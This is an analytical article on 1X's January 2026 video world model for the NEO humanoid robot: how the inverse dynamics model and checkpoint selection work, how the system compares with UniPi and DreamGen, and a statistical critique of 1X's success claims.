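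In 2025, 1X considered written prompts too vague for testing a policy, but their vagueness matters less here. For example, NEO can use either hand for a tissue, so the video model can show either one.

### How the IDM reads movement from two frames

The IDM receives two frames that are eight frames apart and outputs the movements between them. 1X did not give the frame rate, but at 16 frames per second, the gap would be half a second.

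Each frame first goes through Depth Anything, a network that estimates from a single image how far away each part of the scene is. 1X passes the network's internal description of the frame, rather than the finished estimate, to the part that generates movements. Depth is a sensible input because a hand that moves straight away from the camera hardly shifts in the picture and only gets smaller. 1X published no comparison with an IDM that lacked the depth network, but *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also uses depth features in its IDM, as part of a system that turns videos of people into training examples for robots.

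The second part, the flow-matching head, generates the movements. Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion. During training, the program mixes a true movement with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the true movement. In the usual form, with τ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true movement):

Mixture = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × true movement

Correct output = true movement − noise

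If a single joint turned by 10 degrees, the noise is 2 and τ is 0.5, then the mixture is 6 and the correct output is 10 − 2 = 8. The network receives the 6, τ and the two frames, and has to produce the 8. To infer an unknown movement, the program starts from a random number, such as −3, and adds a fraction of the network's output at each step. With perfect outputs of 13 and four equal steps, the number goes from −3 to 0.25, 3.5, 6.75 and finally 10. The real head does this simultaneously for all the joints and every moment between the frames.

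An IDM can identify a movement without information about its purpose. If NEO's hand is four centimetres further left in the second frame, the arm moved it there, whether NEO was reaching for a tissue or waving. 1X could therefore train the IDM on recordings that would be useless for teaching tasks, including random play. Such varied data also helps because an IDM trained only on picking and placing might misidentify the movements of a hand scrubbing a dish.

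1X wrote that its world model can handle new objects and tasks without pretraining on large-scale robot data. That is true of the video model, which was trained on 70 hours of robot data. But NEO also needs the IDM to move, and the IDM was trained on 400 hours. 1X did not say how much of this data came from teleoperation or whether the two sets overlapped.

The IDM's estimates vary a little with the starting noise and the pair of frames, so 1X smooths them by averaging. *DREAMGEN* (Joel Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes moving the window along the video one frame at a time. If 1X does the same, up to eight overlapping pairs cover each moment, and the program can run each pair with several noise values. Four estimates of an elbow angle might be 29, 31, 30 and 34 degrees, which average 31. Without averaging, the arm could jerk as the estimates jumped from one window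 to the next.

Averaging removes only errors that differ between the estimates. If the video shows the hand in the wrong place, every pair of frames will contain the same mistake. Averaging may also soften sudden actions. If the estimates differ on when the fingers close, their average would show the fingers closing gradually.

The IDM is probably not the weakest part of the system. When Joel Jang's team replayed the movements from its own IDM in a simulator, most failures came from the generated videos. However, Lee and colleagues found that their IDM placed the wrists less accurately than a program that tracked the person's hands in the original video, so they used the tracked positions to correct it. 1X's system has no original video of a person to check against.

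### Choosing a video model by its movements

1X used the IDM to choose between checkpoints of the world model, much as it had used a world model in 2025 to choose between checkpoints of a policy. The test needs a recording of NEO with known movements. Each checkpoint generates a video of the task, the IDM infers the movements in it, and a program measures how far they are from the recorded ones, so a video that looks good still scores badly if it implies the wrong movements.

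Comparing the two sequences moment by moment would be unfair to a video in which NEO does the right thing slightly earlier. 1X therefore used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the sequences in time to find the best match. Every value in one sequence must pair with at least one value in the other, and the pairs must stay in order. If a and b are the two sequences, the program fills in a table of costs with this rule:

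D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + the smallest of D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 1)

The last entry is the distance. The next table applies this to an invented example with one joint, whose angle is given in degrees at five moments.

| | Joint angles | Moment-by-moment difference | Time-warping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0, 0, 10, 20, 20 | | |
| Checkpoint A, which moves early | 0, 10, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 0 |
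| Checkpoint B, which stops short | 0, 0, 10, 15, 15 | 10 | 10 |

The simple difference favours checkpoint B, even though its arm would stop before it reached the tissue. Time warping favours checkpoint A, which makes the right movement one moment too soon. A has one more 20 than the recording, but time warping can pair the extra 20 with a 20 in the recording without adding to the difference. B's arm never gets to 20, so stretching the sequence can't remove its error.

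The measure doesn't account for speed, which matters little when NEO handles a tissue but a lot when it handles a full glass. It also penalises a video in which NEO completes the task correctly with the other hand. It favours checkpoints that are good at whatever the test recordings show, and 1X did not say which recordings it used. If they resembled the fine-tuning data, the selected checkpoint was the best at picking and placing, but not necessarily at new tasks.

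Others have since used IDMs in similar ways. *DexWM-Bench* (2026) compares the movements inferred from generated videos with reference movements, and also runs the inferred movements in a simulator to see whether they complete the task. *EVA* (2026) uses an IDM's output as feedback to train the video model further, so that the model learns to generate motion a robot can perform. 1X also mentioned using the IDM's measurements to reject generated videos, but nearly all of its published results used a single video per attempt, so it is unclear how much this filtering contributed.

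### Why NEO's body matters to the method

In 1X's press release, Børnich gave part of the credit to NEO's humanlike design. According to the technical post, the design matters because the video model learned nearly everything about handling objects from video of people, and what it learned is useful only if NEO can succeed by moving as a person would.

A person takes a tissue by pinching it between thumb and fingers and lifting. NEO has fingers and an arm of roughly human proportions, so it can copy this motion fairly directly. A robot with a suction cup would need a different technique, and few videos on the web show one. NEO's body also has to respond to contact as a human body does. Its arms are compliant, so they give way a little when pushed, as human arms do. According to 1X, friction, inertia and contact are then often similar enough to the human case for the model's predictions to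 hold, or in the company's words, "What the model can visualize, NEO usually can do."

The argument is plausible, but 1X did not test it by running the same method on a less humanlike robot. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Lee and colleagues note that human and robot hands differ in shape and joints, so movements can't be converted exactly from one to the other. They also tested their method on two robots, using tasks that only people had demonstrated. The robot whose hands had 6 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) succeeded in 73% of attempts, compared with 47% for the robot whose hands had 20. The robots differed in other ways as well, but having more joints in the hand evidently did not guarantee better results.

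Ye and colleagues improved DreamZero's performance on unfamiliar tasks using either 12 minutes of video of people or 20 minutes of video of a different robot. A video model can apparently learn something useful from bodies unlike the one it will control. The main benefit of NEO's likeness to people may be that 1X can use more human video with less correction.

Video leaves out some information a robot needs, however closely its body resembles a human's. Lee and colleagues note that even a perfect copy of a hand's shape doesn't specify how firmly it must grip. For example, a full carton of milk looks much like an empty one in the starting image, and the generated video will show the fingers in the same position around either one.

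### When the video succeeds and the hand misses

1X reported that NEO sometimes reached too short or too far even though the generated video showed a success. It blamed the video model's training on footage from single cameras, which gives only indirect information about distance. The apparent size of an object depends on its real size divided by how far away it is:

Apparent size ∝ real size / distance

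A box 12 centimetres wide at a distance of 60 centimetres therefore takes up as much of the picture as a 14-centimetre box at 70 centimetres. People can tell the two apart by using both eyes, moving their heads or knowing how big tissue boxes are. A video generator can make the picture look right without determining the box's size or distance.

NEO has to put its hand at a specific distance, though. Suppose the tissue is 60 centimetres from the camera and the model draws NEO's hand 5% too small as it reaches the tissue. No viewer would notice, but the hand would appear to be about 63 centimetres away, and an IDM that judged distance by the hand's size would send the real hand 3 centimetres past the tissue. The depth network inside the IDM can't correct this error, because it works only from the picture it receives. 1X suggested adding depth measurements or a second camera view to the video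 model.

The problem is worse because, according to 1X, the model tended to show tasks being completed even when this took a small violation of physics. The 2025 model had done the same when its training data lacked failures, and 1X described the January fine-tuning data as mainly "high quality" picking and placing. This tendency is partly useful for choosing movements, since NEO needs to see how to take the tissue. But if the tissue in the video slides the last two centimetres into the hand by itself, the real hand closes two centimetres short of the tissue, because the IDM converts only NEO's own motion into commands.

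A person reaching for a tissue corrects such errors without thinking, by watching the hand. NEO could not do this.

### Twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of movement

The video model took 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video, on a server with several graphics processors. The IDM took one more second. If sending the data takes no time, a request runs as follows:

| Time since the camera image | What happens |
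|---|---|
| 0–11 seconds | The video model generates the video |
| 11–12 seconds | The IDM infers the movements |
| 12–17 seconds | NEO moves |

The image is 12 seconds old when NEO starts to move and 17 seconds old when it stops. NEO follows its plan to the end, and new camera images can't change the plan along the way, which engineers call open-loop control. If someone moves the tissue box five seconds after making the request, NEO reaches for where the box was. If its fingers miss the tissue two seconds into the movement, it still lifts its hand for the remaining three seconds.

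This rules out any task in which NEO has to react, such as catching a cup as it tips over. It is also hard for NEO to judge when to stop pouring, or to press harder on a stubborn stain. NEO can take part in simple exchanges with people, but only because the model predicts the person's behaviour as well. If the video shows someone holding out a hand after three seconds and the real person takes five, NEO will not wait.

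Most objects in a home stay where they are, so a plan that is slow to generate can still work for a tissue box on a table. The delay matters more in longer chores. One that needs 30 seconds of movement would take six clips. If NEO took a new image before each clip, the chore would last 102 seconds, and NEO would stand still for 72 of them, but the new images would let it notice a missed tissue and try again. 1X described this kind of replanning, with some memory of earlier clips, as future work. Generating the next clip while NEO carries out the current one would remove the pauses only if the whole process became at least 2.4 times faster, and the plan would then start from a predicted scene instead of a real one.

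A video model of this size can run with a shorter delay. A month later, Ye and colleagues reported that they had made DreamZero, which also has 14 billion parameters, 38 times faster, so that it could produce new movements about seven times a second. After each batch of movements, DreamZero replaces the frames it generated with real ones from the camera, so mistakes in the video do not build up. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that each run supplies the next 1.6 seconds of motion, and that reaching this speed took two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre processors.

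Neither system would run fast enough on a processor inside a robot. Redwood, 1X's 2025 policy, ran on NEO's own processor about five times a second, but the January video model has nearly 90 times as many parameters. 1X's *Developing NEO's AI Using NVIDIA's Robotics Platform* (March 2026) stated that trained models need to run directly on the robot with minimal delay, and named NVIDIA's Jetson Thor as the processor for this. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a Thor has about a tenth of the computing power of a B200 data-centre processor, and that DreamZero running on a Thor would produce new movements less than once a second.

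## What did the January 2026 model take from the earlier work?

1X gave all three of its world models the same name, but the January 2026 model differed from the other two in its inputs and its job. The table draws on the 2024 post by Monas and Jang, 1X's 2025 technical report and 1X's January 2026 post.

| | 2024 model | 2025 model | January 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Past frames and robot movements | Starting frames and robot movements | One starting image and a written instruction |
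| Output | Video | Video and a success score | Video, which an IDM converts into movements |
| Training data | Thousands of hours of EVE recordings | Web video, then recordings of EVE and NEO, including failures | Web video, 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of robot data (400 hours for the IDM) |
| Robot | EVE | EVE and NEO | NEO |
| Job | Simulate EVE in order to test policies | Compare policies and checkpoints | Choose NEO's movements |

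The 2024 and 2025 models generated video from the robot's movements. In January 2026, 1X reversed the order, first generating a video of success and then working out the movements from it.

In principle, 1X could have used the 2025 model to choose movements without this reversal, by having a program try many sequences of movements in the model and keep the one with the highest predicted score. This is difficult because there are so many possible sequences. If ten joints can each turn one way, turn the other way or stay still at five successive moments, there are 3<sup>50</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, possibilities. The 2025 model also needed recorded attempts at a task to judge that task well, so it would have been a poor guide to tasks NEO had never tried. A model that generates a video of success from an instruction needs neither the search nor the recorded attempts, although NEO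 may be unable to do what the video shows.

### What carried over within 1X

Daniel Ho worked on the 2024 contest, the 2025 report and the January 2026 launch, and Jack Monas worked on both the 2024 and 2025 models. In November 2024, they called predicting a robot's performance before testing it "our ultimate goal". In January 2026, 1X's press release quoted Ho, an AI researcher at the company, on turning any prompt into a robot action. 1X credited the January post only to its "AI Team", so it is unclear how many of the earlier contributors worked on the new model.

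1X also trained the 2025 and 2026 models in the same order, first on web video and then on its own recordings. But this order was common by then, and other researchers had used it for robots as early as 2023, so it is weak evidence that the January model was developed from the 2025 one.

Nine days after the launch, Eric Jang announced that he was leaving 1X and described a longer-running plan. He wrote that progress in deep learning usually comes from using a few "magical objects" that generalise much better than expected. From 2018 to 2021 he had bet on imitation learning with large amounts of data, in BC-Z, a policy that could follow instructions it had not seen in training. He wrote that the next such object "we bet on at 1X was video models", and he gave the January update as an example of the company's progress towards general autonomy.

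This fits Børnich's account of years of development, but Jang wrote it after the launch and did not say when 1X made the bet. In his June 2024 talk, he still listed it as an open question whether predicting future images wasted a robot model's parameters.

In September 2026, Jang wrote that he used to think home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperated recordings from customers' homes, much as Tesla had relied on its customers' driving. He now thinks a model can learn general abilities from other kinds of data, such as first-person video of people, and needs only a little robot data to learn control. 1X trained the January model this way. Jang did not say when he changed his mind, but the first-person video work he cites is from 2026, so 1X may have settled on the January data mixture fairly late.

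### The contest winners who made the model faster

The public contest is also linked to the January model. 1X said it built the system for running the model on several graphics processors with "our friends at Verda (Antonio and Aditya)". Antonio Dominguez and Aditya Jitta were members of Revontuli, the team that won the contest's last round in October 2025. Mereu and colleagues listed both as working at DataCrunch, a cloud computing company whose processors the team used for training.

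DataCrunch and Verda are the same company. It announced that it would start using the name Verda on 17 November 2025, between the contest and 1X's launch. Verda's *Inference API for SOTA AI Models* lists Antonio J. Dominguez as its head of AI and 1X among its customers and partners. The two people 1X thanked are therefore almost certainly the contest entrants.

1X credited them with helping to run the model, not with designing or training it. 1X did not say whether it had met them through the contest.

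### UniPi turned instructions into video and video into movements

1X wrote that it was following "existing works like DreamGen and UniPi" in using one network to generate a video and another to infer the movements. Du, Yang and colleagues presented UniPi, the older of the two, in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023). They designed it to address the problem that different robots take different commands, so a policy that outputs one robot's commands can't easily learn from recordings of another. But a camera can film any robot, and a person can describe what it is doing. They therefore used a video diffusion model for the planning, and a small network trained for the particular robot only to convert the plan into commands.

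UniPi generates a few widely spaced frames first and then fills in the gaps. It also receives the starting image again as it generates each frame, so that the scene does not drift away from the real one. A simulated robot arm completed 13% of placing tasks with familiar instructions without the starting image, 52% with it, and 59% with all the features together.

In the main experiment, the arm had to pick up a white block, put it in a bowl to colour it, and place it on a plate as instructed. Du and colleagues trained UniPi on 70% of the instructions and tested it on both those and the remaining 30%.

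| Method | New placing instructions | New instructions about relative position |
|---|---|---|
| UniPi | 60.1% | 46.1% |
| Diffusion model that generates movements directly | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Best of the other three methods | 13.2% | 9.1% |

The comparison with the other diffusion model is the most relevant to 1X, because that model generated movements directly from the image and instruction, without a video. Generating the video first worked much better here. But the new instructions only combined familiar elements in new ways, such as a different colour with a different position. The arm still had to pick up a block and put it down, so the experiment did not test whether UniPi could learn a new kind of movement.

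Du and colleagues trained a version of UniPi on 14 million captioned videos and a much larger set of captioned images from the web, then on about 5,800 recordings of real robots. A classifier judged from the last frame of each generated video whether the task had been completed. It accepted 77.1% of the videos, compared with 72.6% for a version without the web training. This suggests that web video helps a model generate videos of a robot completing a task. However, Du and colleagues did not run UniPi on a real robot. Their result does not show that the improvement carries over when the videos are converted into movements, which 1X needed for NEO.

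UniPi also had the January model's main practical weakness. It could take a minute to generate a highly realistic video, and in the experiments the arm carried out the whole plan without using new images. Du and colleagues noted that the system could replan after every step, but chose not to because of the computation required.

### DreamGen used generated videos to train another policy

Joel Jang and colleagues at NVIDIA applied the idea to real robots in DreamGen, published in May 2025. Its first three steps are close to 1X's: adapt a general video generator to a robot, have it generate videos from starting images and instructions, and use an IDM to infer the movements. DreamGen also has a fourth step, which trains a separate policy on the videos and movements. That policy controls the robot using live images from its camera.

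The main experiment used GR1, a humanoid robot made by Fourier. The team adapted the video generator with about 2,900 recordings of GR1 picking things up and putting them down. The team then used it to generate 50 videos for each of 14 behaviours not in the recordings, such as opening a microwave, and trained a policy on those videos alone. That policy scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for the same kind of policy trained on the original recordings.

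The scores include partial credit. A robot that picked up the bottle in the pouring task got half a point even if it did not pour, which is partly why the policy trained on picking and placing scored above zero. The DreamGen policy's scores also varied widely between tasks, with 95% at watering flowers, 20% at ironing a shirt and 10% at closing a lunchbox. On 13 tasks in places where GR1 had never collected data, it averaged 28.5%, while the comparison policy scored zero.

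These results are better evidence for 1X's approach than UniPi's results are, because the tasks required new movements from a real humanoid. They also show that a video generator can learn what a robot looks like from recordings of a narrow set of tasks and then generate video of it doing something else. 1X relied on the same ability when it adapted its own generator to NEO, using recordings that nearly all showed picking and placing.

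The video generator Wan 2.1 needed training on recordings of the GR1 robot before it could follow instructions for new behaviours. Joel Jang's team tested it with a set of 47 starting images and instructions. Before the training, none of its videos followed the instruction, according to OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training on 100 recordings, GPT-4o judged that 72% did, and human judges put the figure at 74.5%.

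The DreamGen team trained a separate policy because the best video generators were too slow to control a robot in real time. Generating 240,000 examples for one set of simulated tasks took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of one processor's time per example. The engineers do this work before the robot starts, and the finished policy can react quickly. NEO's owner has to wait for 1X's system to generate a new video each time, but the robot can attempt a new request without anyone first generating examples and training a policy.

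| | UniPi | DreamGen | January 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What controls the robot | Movements inferred from the video | A policy trained on generated examples | Movements inferred from the video |
| Robot used to test new tasks | Simulated arm | Real GR1 | Real NEO |
| First-person human video for the video model | None reported | None reported | 900 hours |
| Data for the IDM | A separate set, which can come from a simulator | Usually the same recordings as for the video model | 400 hours, including random play |

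1X used generated video to control the robot directly, as UniPi did, and adapted a large existing video generator to a real humanoid, as DreamGen did. It also took DreamGen's method of inferring movements from two frames in a window that slides along the video. 1X's own changes included adding a stage of training on human video, training the IDM on broader data and building the IDM around depth estimation.

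### Did 1X reuse its old models or EVE's recordings?

1X did not say that the January model contained any part of the 2024 or 2025 models, or that it had learned from the thousands of hours of EVE recordings. 1X could still have reused earlier work despite the models' different inputs. Revontuli had turned a text-conditioned generator into one that followed robot movements, and 1X could have tried the reverse.

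Several of 1X's statements suggest that the January 2026 model did not learn from EVE's recordings. The company said that the last stage of the video model's training used recordings specific to NEO. It also said that the model could handle new tasks without pretraining on large-scale robot data, which would be a strange claim if the model had learned from thousands of hours of EVE recordings. The robot data 1X listed for the new system totaled at most 470 hours. EVE's recordings would also have been of limited use to the IDM, which had to output movements for NEO's joints and hands.

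The video generator probably came from outside 1X. For the January model, 1X fine-tuned a generator that it did not name. When 1X opened its world-model laboratory in June 2026, Børnich said the reason was that reaching full autonomy fastest required "pre-training your own video foundation models". Sam Sinha, whom 1X had hired from the video company Luma AI to lead the laboratory, said that embodied AI was "too important to be a fine-tuning problem".

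The company also did not mention using the 2025 model to check the new one. After the IDM had inferred the movements for pulling out a tissue, an action-conditioned model like the 2025 one could have predicted their result before NEO moved. 1X instead suggested that a vision-language model could choose between several generated videos. But if the tissue in a video slides into the hand by itself, a vision-language model given only that video may still choose it. An action-conditioned model would start again from the real camera image and could predict that the hand would miss the tissue.

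The check might not have worked well. The 2025 model handled unfamiliar objects poorly, and 1X wanted the January model to work with such objects. An action-conditioned model that also tended to predict success might have repeated the mistake in the video.

In 2024, Monas and Jang expected to move from testing policies in a learned simulator to training them there. In its June 2025 announcement, 1X likewise anticipated synthetic robot data that would be indistinguishable from real data. DreamGen, which trained a policy on generated examples, is closer to both plans than the system 1X launched. In January 2026, 1X still wanted NEO to learn by practice, but it planned to use NEO's experience in the real world. It argued that a robot that sometimes succeeds at many tasks can collect its own examples and improve from them.

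### Robot failures and human video

1X seems to have reached different conclusions about data in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it compared several data sources, including human video, and found that its policies' own attempts mattered most, especially the failed ones. In 2026 it found that first-person human video improved the generated videos of new tasks.

The difference makes sense because the 2025 model had to judge movements and the 2026 model had to suggest them. Bayes' rule shows what a judge needs to know:

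P(success | movement) = p(movement | success) × P(success) / p(movement)

p(movement) = p(movement | success) × P(success) + p(movement | failure) × P(failure)

Suppose that half of a robot's attempts to grasp a mug succeed. The robot closes its gripper a little early in 10% of the successful attempts and 30% of the failed ones. The chance of success after closing early is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. A model trained only on successes can learn the 10% figure but not the 30%, so it can't learn that closing early predicts failure.

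A model that suggests movements doesn't need the 30%. It mainly needs to learn p(movement | success), or what a good grasp looks like. Videos of people show many good grasps, but they show much less about the particular ways a robot's policy misses.

1X also tested the two models on different kinds of tasks. In 2025 it measured how well the model predicted success on tasks it had robot recordings of. In 2026 people judged whether generated videos were plausible and showed NEO completing the task. Human video helped with new tasks and unfamiliar objects, but made no difference or slightly worsened results on tasks the robot data already covered. 1X suggested that the human video diluted the robot data in those cases. Both results are consistent with human video being most useful where robot recordings are missing.

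1X did not report training the January model with and without data on robot failures, so this explanation remains untested. Such data might have helped the January model too, since its videos sometimes showed successes that NEO could not reproduce. The training plan for the new laboratory includes both human video and attempts by NEO's own policies.

### How long were the "years"?

In their post of 17 September 2024, Monas and Jang wrote that 1X had gathered its EVE recordings "over the last year", so data collection began around September 2023.

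| Starting point | Date | Time until the launch on 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of EVE data | About September 2023 | About 2 years and 4 months |
| First public data and contest | 18 June 2024 | Almost 19 months |
| 2024 model | 17 September 2024 | Almost 16 months |
| DreamGen | May 2025 | About 8 months |
| 2025 model | 16 June 2025 | Almost 7 months |

Børnich could therefore fairly speak of "years", but only by counting from when 1X began collecting data that the January model probably did not use. 1X also needed recordings to train EVE's policies, so it may have started recording well before it began work on the 2024 model.

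Børnich said the years had gone into both the world model and "making NEO's design as close to human as possible". 1X was already planning NEO in March 2023, almost three years before the January 2026 launch of the model.

1X already had policies that followed instructions in words, such as the one that moved EVE in the Shelf task. Only the text-conditioned world model was new in January 2026. In June 2025 the company still contrasted the exact movements its simulator needed with "loose directives" in words. The one sign that Børnich was already interested in planning with world models is in NVIDIA's notes for a podcast about 1X, from shortly before a conference that began on 10 June 2025. They list a segment on how world models let robots "search backwards from the goal". That phrase could describe the January method, but it could equally describe a search through possible movements with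 an action-conditioned model.

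## How well did the evidence support the claim that NEO can do anything asked?

On 12 January 2026, 1X published a press release and a technical post about the same system. In the press release, the 1X researcher Daniel Ho said that "you can turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". In the technical post, 1X reported that NEO had failed all 30 attempts to pour cereal and all 30 attempts to draw a smiley face.

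Strictly speaking, both can be true. The video model generates a video for any sentence, and the IDM converts any video into movements, so NEO always does something. Each failed attempt to pour cereal was a fully autonomous robot action. But in that sense, the claim would be true even of a robot that failed at every task. If Ho meant that NEO completes whatever its owner asks, 1X's own results contradict the claim. 1X was more careful in its list of AI research, where it invited people to ask NEO anything and "watch it attempt the task entirely autonomously".

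The press release also claimed, with no published evidence, that the model copes with changes in lighting and clutter and maintains its composure "amid rapid environmental shifts". However, NEO planned each movement from a single image, which was about 17 seconds old by the time the movement ended. 1X reported no trials in which the surroundings changed during an attempt.

### Three meanings of "learn"

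Børnich said that NEO could now "learn from internet-scale video" and was starting to teach itself. "Learn" can mean several things, and 1X had much better evidence for some of them than for others.

"Learning" can mean gaining knowledge in training. The video generator that 1X adapted had already learned from web footage, which presumably included people ironing shirts, before NEO was asked to iron one. The owner supplies only a request, and the knowledge is already in the model. 1X did not demonstrate NEO picking up a skill from a clip shown to it by an owner, though the headline of The Robot Report's *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026), which added "by watching videos", might suggest that it can.

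"Learn" can also mean attempting an unfamiliar task without further training (zero-shot performance). The technical post contains real evidence of this. According to the press release, NEO ironed a shirt and opened a sliding door "without any prior examples in its dataset", but that phrase can only refer to robot data. 1X credited web video and first-person human video for NEO's ability to use both hands together. NEO therefore had examples of a kind, though not the expensive ones that an operator records with a robot.

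Finally, "learn" can mean improving through practice. NEO would try to iron a shirt, a person or program would judge the result, and further training would make the next attempt better. In the press release, 1X wrote in the present tense that the model enables NEO to "collect its own data and master new capabilities autonomously". In the technical post, however, 1X described NEO teaching itself as a future ability and reported no experiment in which practice raised NEO's success rate.

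### Eight tasks, 30 attempts each

1X measured NEO's success at eight tasks. Its chart shows bars without numbers for steaming a shirt, grabbing chips, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish, and it labels drawing a smiley face and pouring cereal with a zero. 1X described the success rates as stable across different kinds of movement but acknowledged that pouring and drawing were still difficult.

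NEO sometimes succeeded at six tasks, and 1X classed only one of them, grabbing chips, as familiar. The other five were therefore outside NEO's robot training data. These five successes are the strongest result in the post, because nearly all the robot data used to train the video model showed picking and placing, while scrubbing a dish or steaming a shirt takes a different motion.

Thirty attempts give only a rough success rate. If NEO succeeds in half of them, the standard error is 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 68%. 1X's error bars show one standard error, so they cover only about half of that range. Scores of zero are uncertain too. If NEO could pour cereal 9.5% of the time, it would still fail all 30 attempts in one test out of 20.

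The trials were also very short, because 1X used one five-second generated video per attempt. Five seconds is long enough to push an iron across some cloth but not to iron a shirt, and 1X did not say what it counted as success. Two minutes of ironing would take 24 videos. If NEO carried out each one correctly 95% of the time and could not repair a mistake, it would finish the job only 29% of the time.

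The press release also mentions NEO packing a lunch box, operating a toilet seat and brushing a person's hair, but 1X gave no success rates for these tasks. In the technical post, it called clips of such tasks "anecdotal examples". 1X also did not publish a success rate for picking up unfamiliar objects, although its 2025 model had handled them poorly and the new claim covered objects that NEO had never seen.

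Eight tasks are too few to support a claim about any prompt. If 1X had picked them at random from everything owners might ask for, some success on six of the eight would mean that NEO might sometimes succeed at anywhere from 35% to 97% of all requests. 1X chose the tasks itself, so even that range may be too favourable.

1X also presented the world model as an improvement on VLAs, which need far more robot data. But it did not run Redwood or any other VLA on the eight tasks, so the trials do not show how much better the world model was, or whether it was better on familiar tasks.

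### Picking the best of eight videos

1X found that NEO almost never succeeded when it followed an obviously wrong generated video, such as one that showed it picking up the whole tissue box instead of pulling out a tissue. The company therefore tried generating eight videos at once and using only the best. NEO's success rate at pulling a tissue was 30% with one video and 45% with the best of eight.

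1X did not give the number of attempts in this test. It can't have been 30 for each method, because 13 successes would be 43% and 14 would be 47%. Twenty attempts each would fit both figures exactly, with six successes for one video and nine for the best of eight. The standard error of the difference would then be:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points

The eight-video method's lead is also 15 points, or three successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about −15 to +45 points. If choosing between videos made no difference, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. Even with 40 attempts per method, the interval would include zero. 1X would need about 160 attempts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of this size.

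If the improvement is real, 45% is still surprisingly low. Suppose the eight videos succeeded or failed independently, and someone could always spot one that would work. NEO would then fail only if all eight were bad:

1 − 0.70<sup>8</sup> = 0.94, or 94%

A more likely explanation is that people can recognise a video of the wrong action but not one in which the hand is slightly too far away. The success rate then depends on two things:

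Success rate = share of videos that look right × success rate when the video looks right

With eight videos to choose from, at least one will nearly always look right, so the second factor is about 45%. The share of single videos that look right is then 0.30 / 0.45, or about two thirds. These are rough estimates from very few attempts, but they suggest that NEO missed the tissue more than half the time even with a good-looking video. Generating 80 videos instead of eight would hardly help. More accurate distance estimates would help, and 1X had already identified poor depth as a cause of missed grasps.

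The test may not have been fully autonomous either. 1X wrote that a person can choose the video and that a vision-language model could do so instead, but it left developing such methods for later and did not say who chose the videos in this test.

### Did human video and longer captions help?

1X compared three versions of the model. One had neither the first-person human video nor the detailed captions, another had only the captions, and the full model had both. People then watched videos from each version and accepted those that were physically plausible, showed the task being completed and showed movements that NEO could make.

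The company used three sets of 500 starting images and prompts:

- **Familiar tasks:** mostly picking and placing, made harder by clutter and awkward object positions.
- **New tasks:** whisking in a bowl, pulling a tissue, picking the bigger of two objects, using both hands and others, filmed against simple backgrounds.
- **Unfamiliar objects:** picking tasks only, with starting images from an image generator that placed random household objects in random surroundings.

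Longer captions raised the acceptance rate on all three sets. Human video raised it for new tasks and unfamiliar objects but not for familiar tasks. With 500 videos per set, the standard error of each rate is at most about 2 percentage points, so these comparisons are much more precise than the robot trials. But the acceptance rate measures whether a video looks right, and the tissue result suggests that NEO often fails even when the video looks right.

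1X did not test a model trained on human video with short captions, so it measured the effect of longer captions only in models trained without human video, and the effect of human video only in models trained with longer captions. Human video might help little when captions are two words long, because the model would have trouble connecting the movements with the words.

The company also ran all three versions on NEO, with 30 attempts per version at each of six tasks, or 540 in total. All three did about equally well at grabbing chips, the familiar task. Only the full model ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish, the hardest task, while the other two misinterpreted the instruction and failed all 60 of their attempts. If the full model succeeded even three times in 30, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On tasks with success rates near 50%, however, two versions would have to differ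 by about 25 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

These trials were not blind, unlike 1X's 2025 tests on EVE. The company used the same robot and setting for all three versions but wrote that it added no further controls "with blind evaluation or checkpoint selection". An operator who knows that the full model is running might unintentionally place the dish slightly closer to NEO's hand or count a weak scrub as a success. One version might also have had a better checkpoint than another. These problems probably don't explain why two versions misunderstood the instruction to scrub, but either could produce a difference of a few successes in 30 trials.

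Together, the comparisons give moderate evidence that human video helps NEO with unfamiliar tasks. They support 1X's claim about knowledge from training much better than its claim that NEO can act on any prompt.

### Is some success enough to start with?

1X argued that "nonzero success across a broad set of tasks" was enough for NEO to start improving itself, even if it was not yet reliable. A robot needs some successful attempts at a task to have good examples of its own to learn from. It can then train on them and succeed more often, without an operator demonstrating the task.

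The argument is reasonable, but the success rate still matters. Each attempt took about 17 seconds, including video generation. The table shows how long NEO would need to collect 100 successes, not counting the time to put the objects back. The last column assumes that a program judges each attempt and correctly identifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures. These figures are illustrative and don't come from 1X.

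| True success rate | Attempts for 100 successes | Time | Share of apparent successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 333 | 1.6 hours | 79% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 9.4 hours | 32% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 47 hours | 8% |
| 0% | No number is enough | | 0% |

If NEO succeeded in 5% of its attempts, two thirds of those that the program accepted as successes would be failures, and training on them could make NEO worse. A fleet of robots could collect attempts quickly, but that would not make the program's judgments more accurate. 1X's claim that NEO "can only improve from here" is therefore too optimistic. To learn pouring and drawing, NEO would also need practice at related tasks or human demonstrations.

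A sceptic could also doubt the results because 1X chose the tasks, ran the trials and judged the outcomes while it was taking orders for the robot. The results may still be accurate, and a company trying to hide its failures would probably not have published two zeros. But the trials support only the claim that NEO could sometimes complete short tasks that no operator had demonstrated, which is a smaller claim than the one in the press release.

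### A new laboratory and a different recipe

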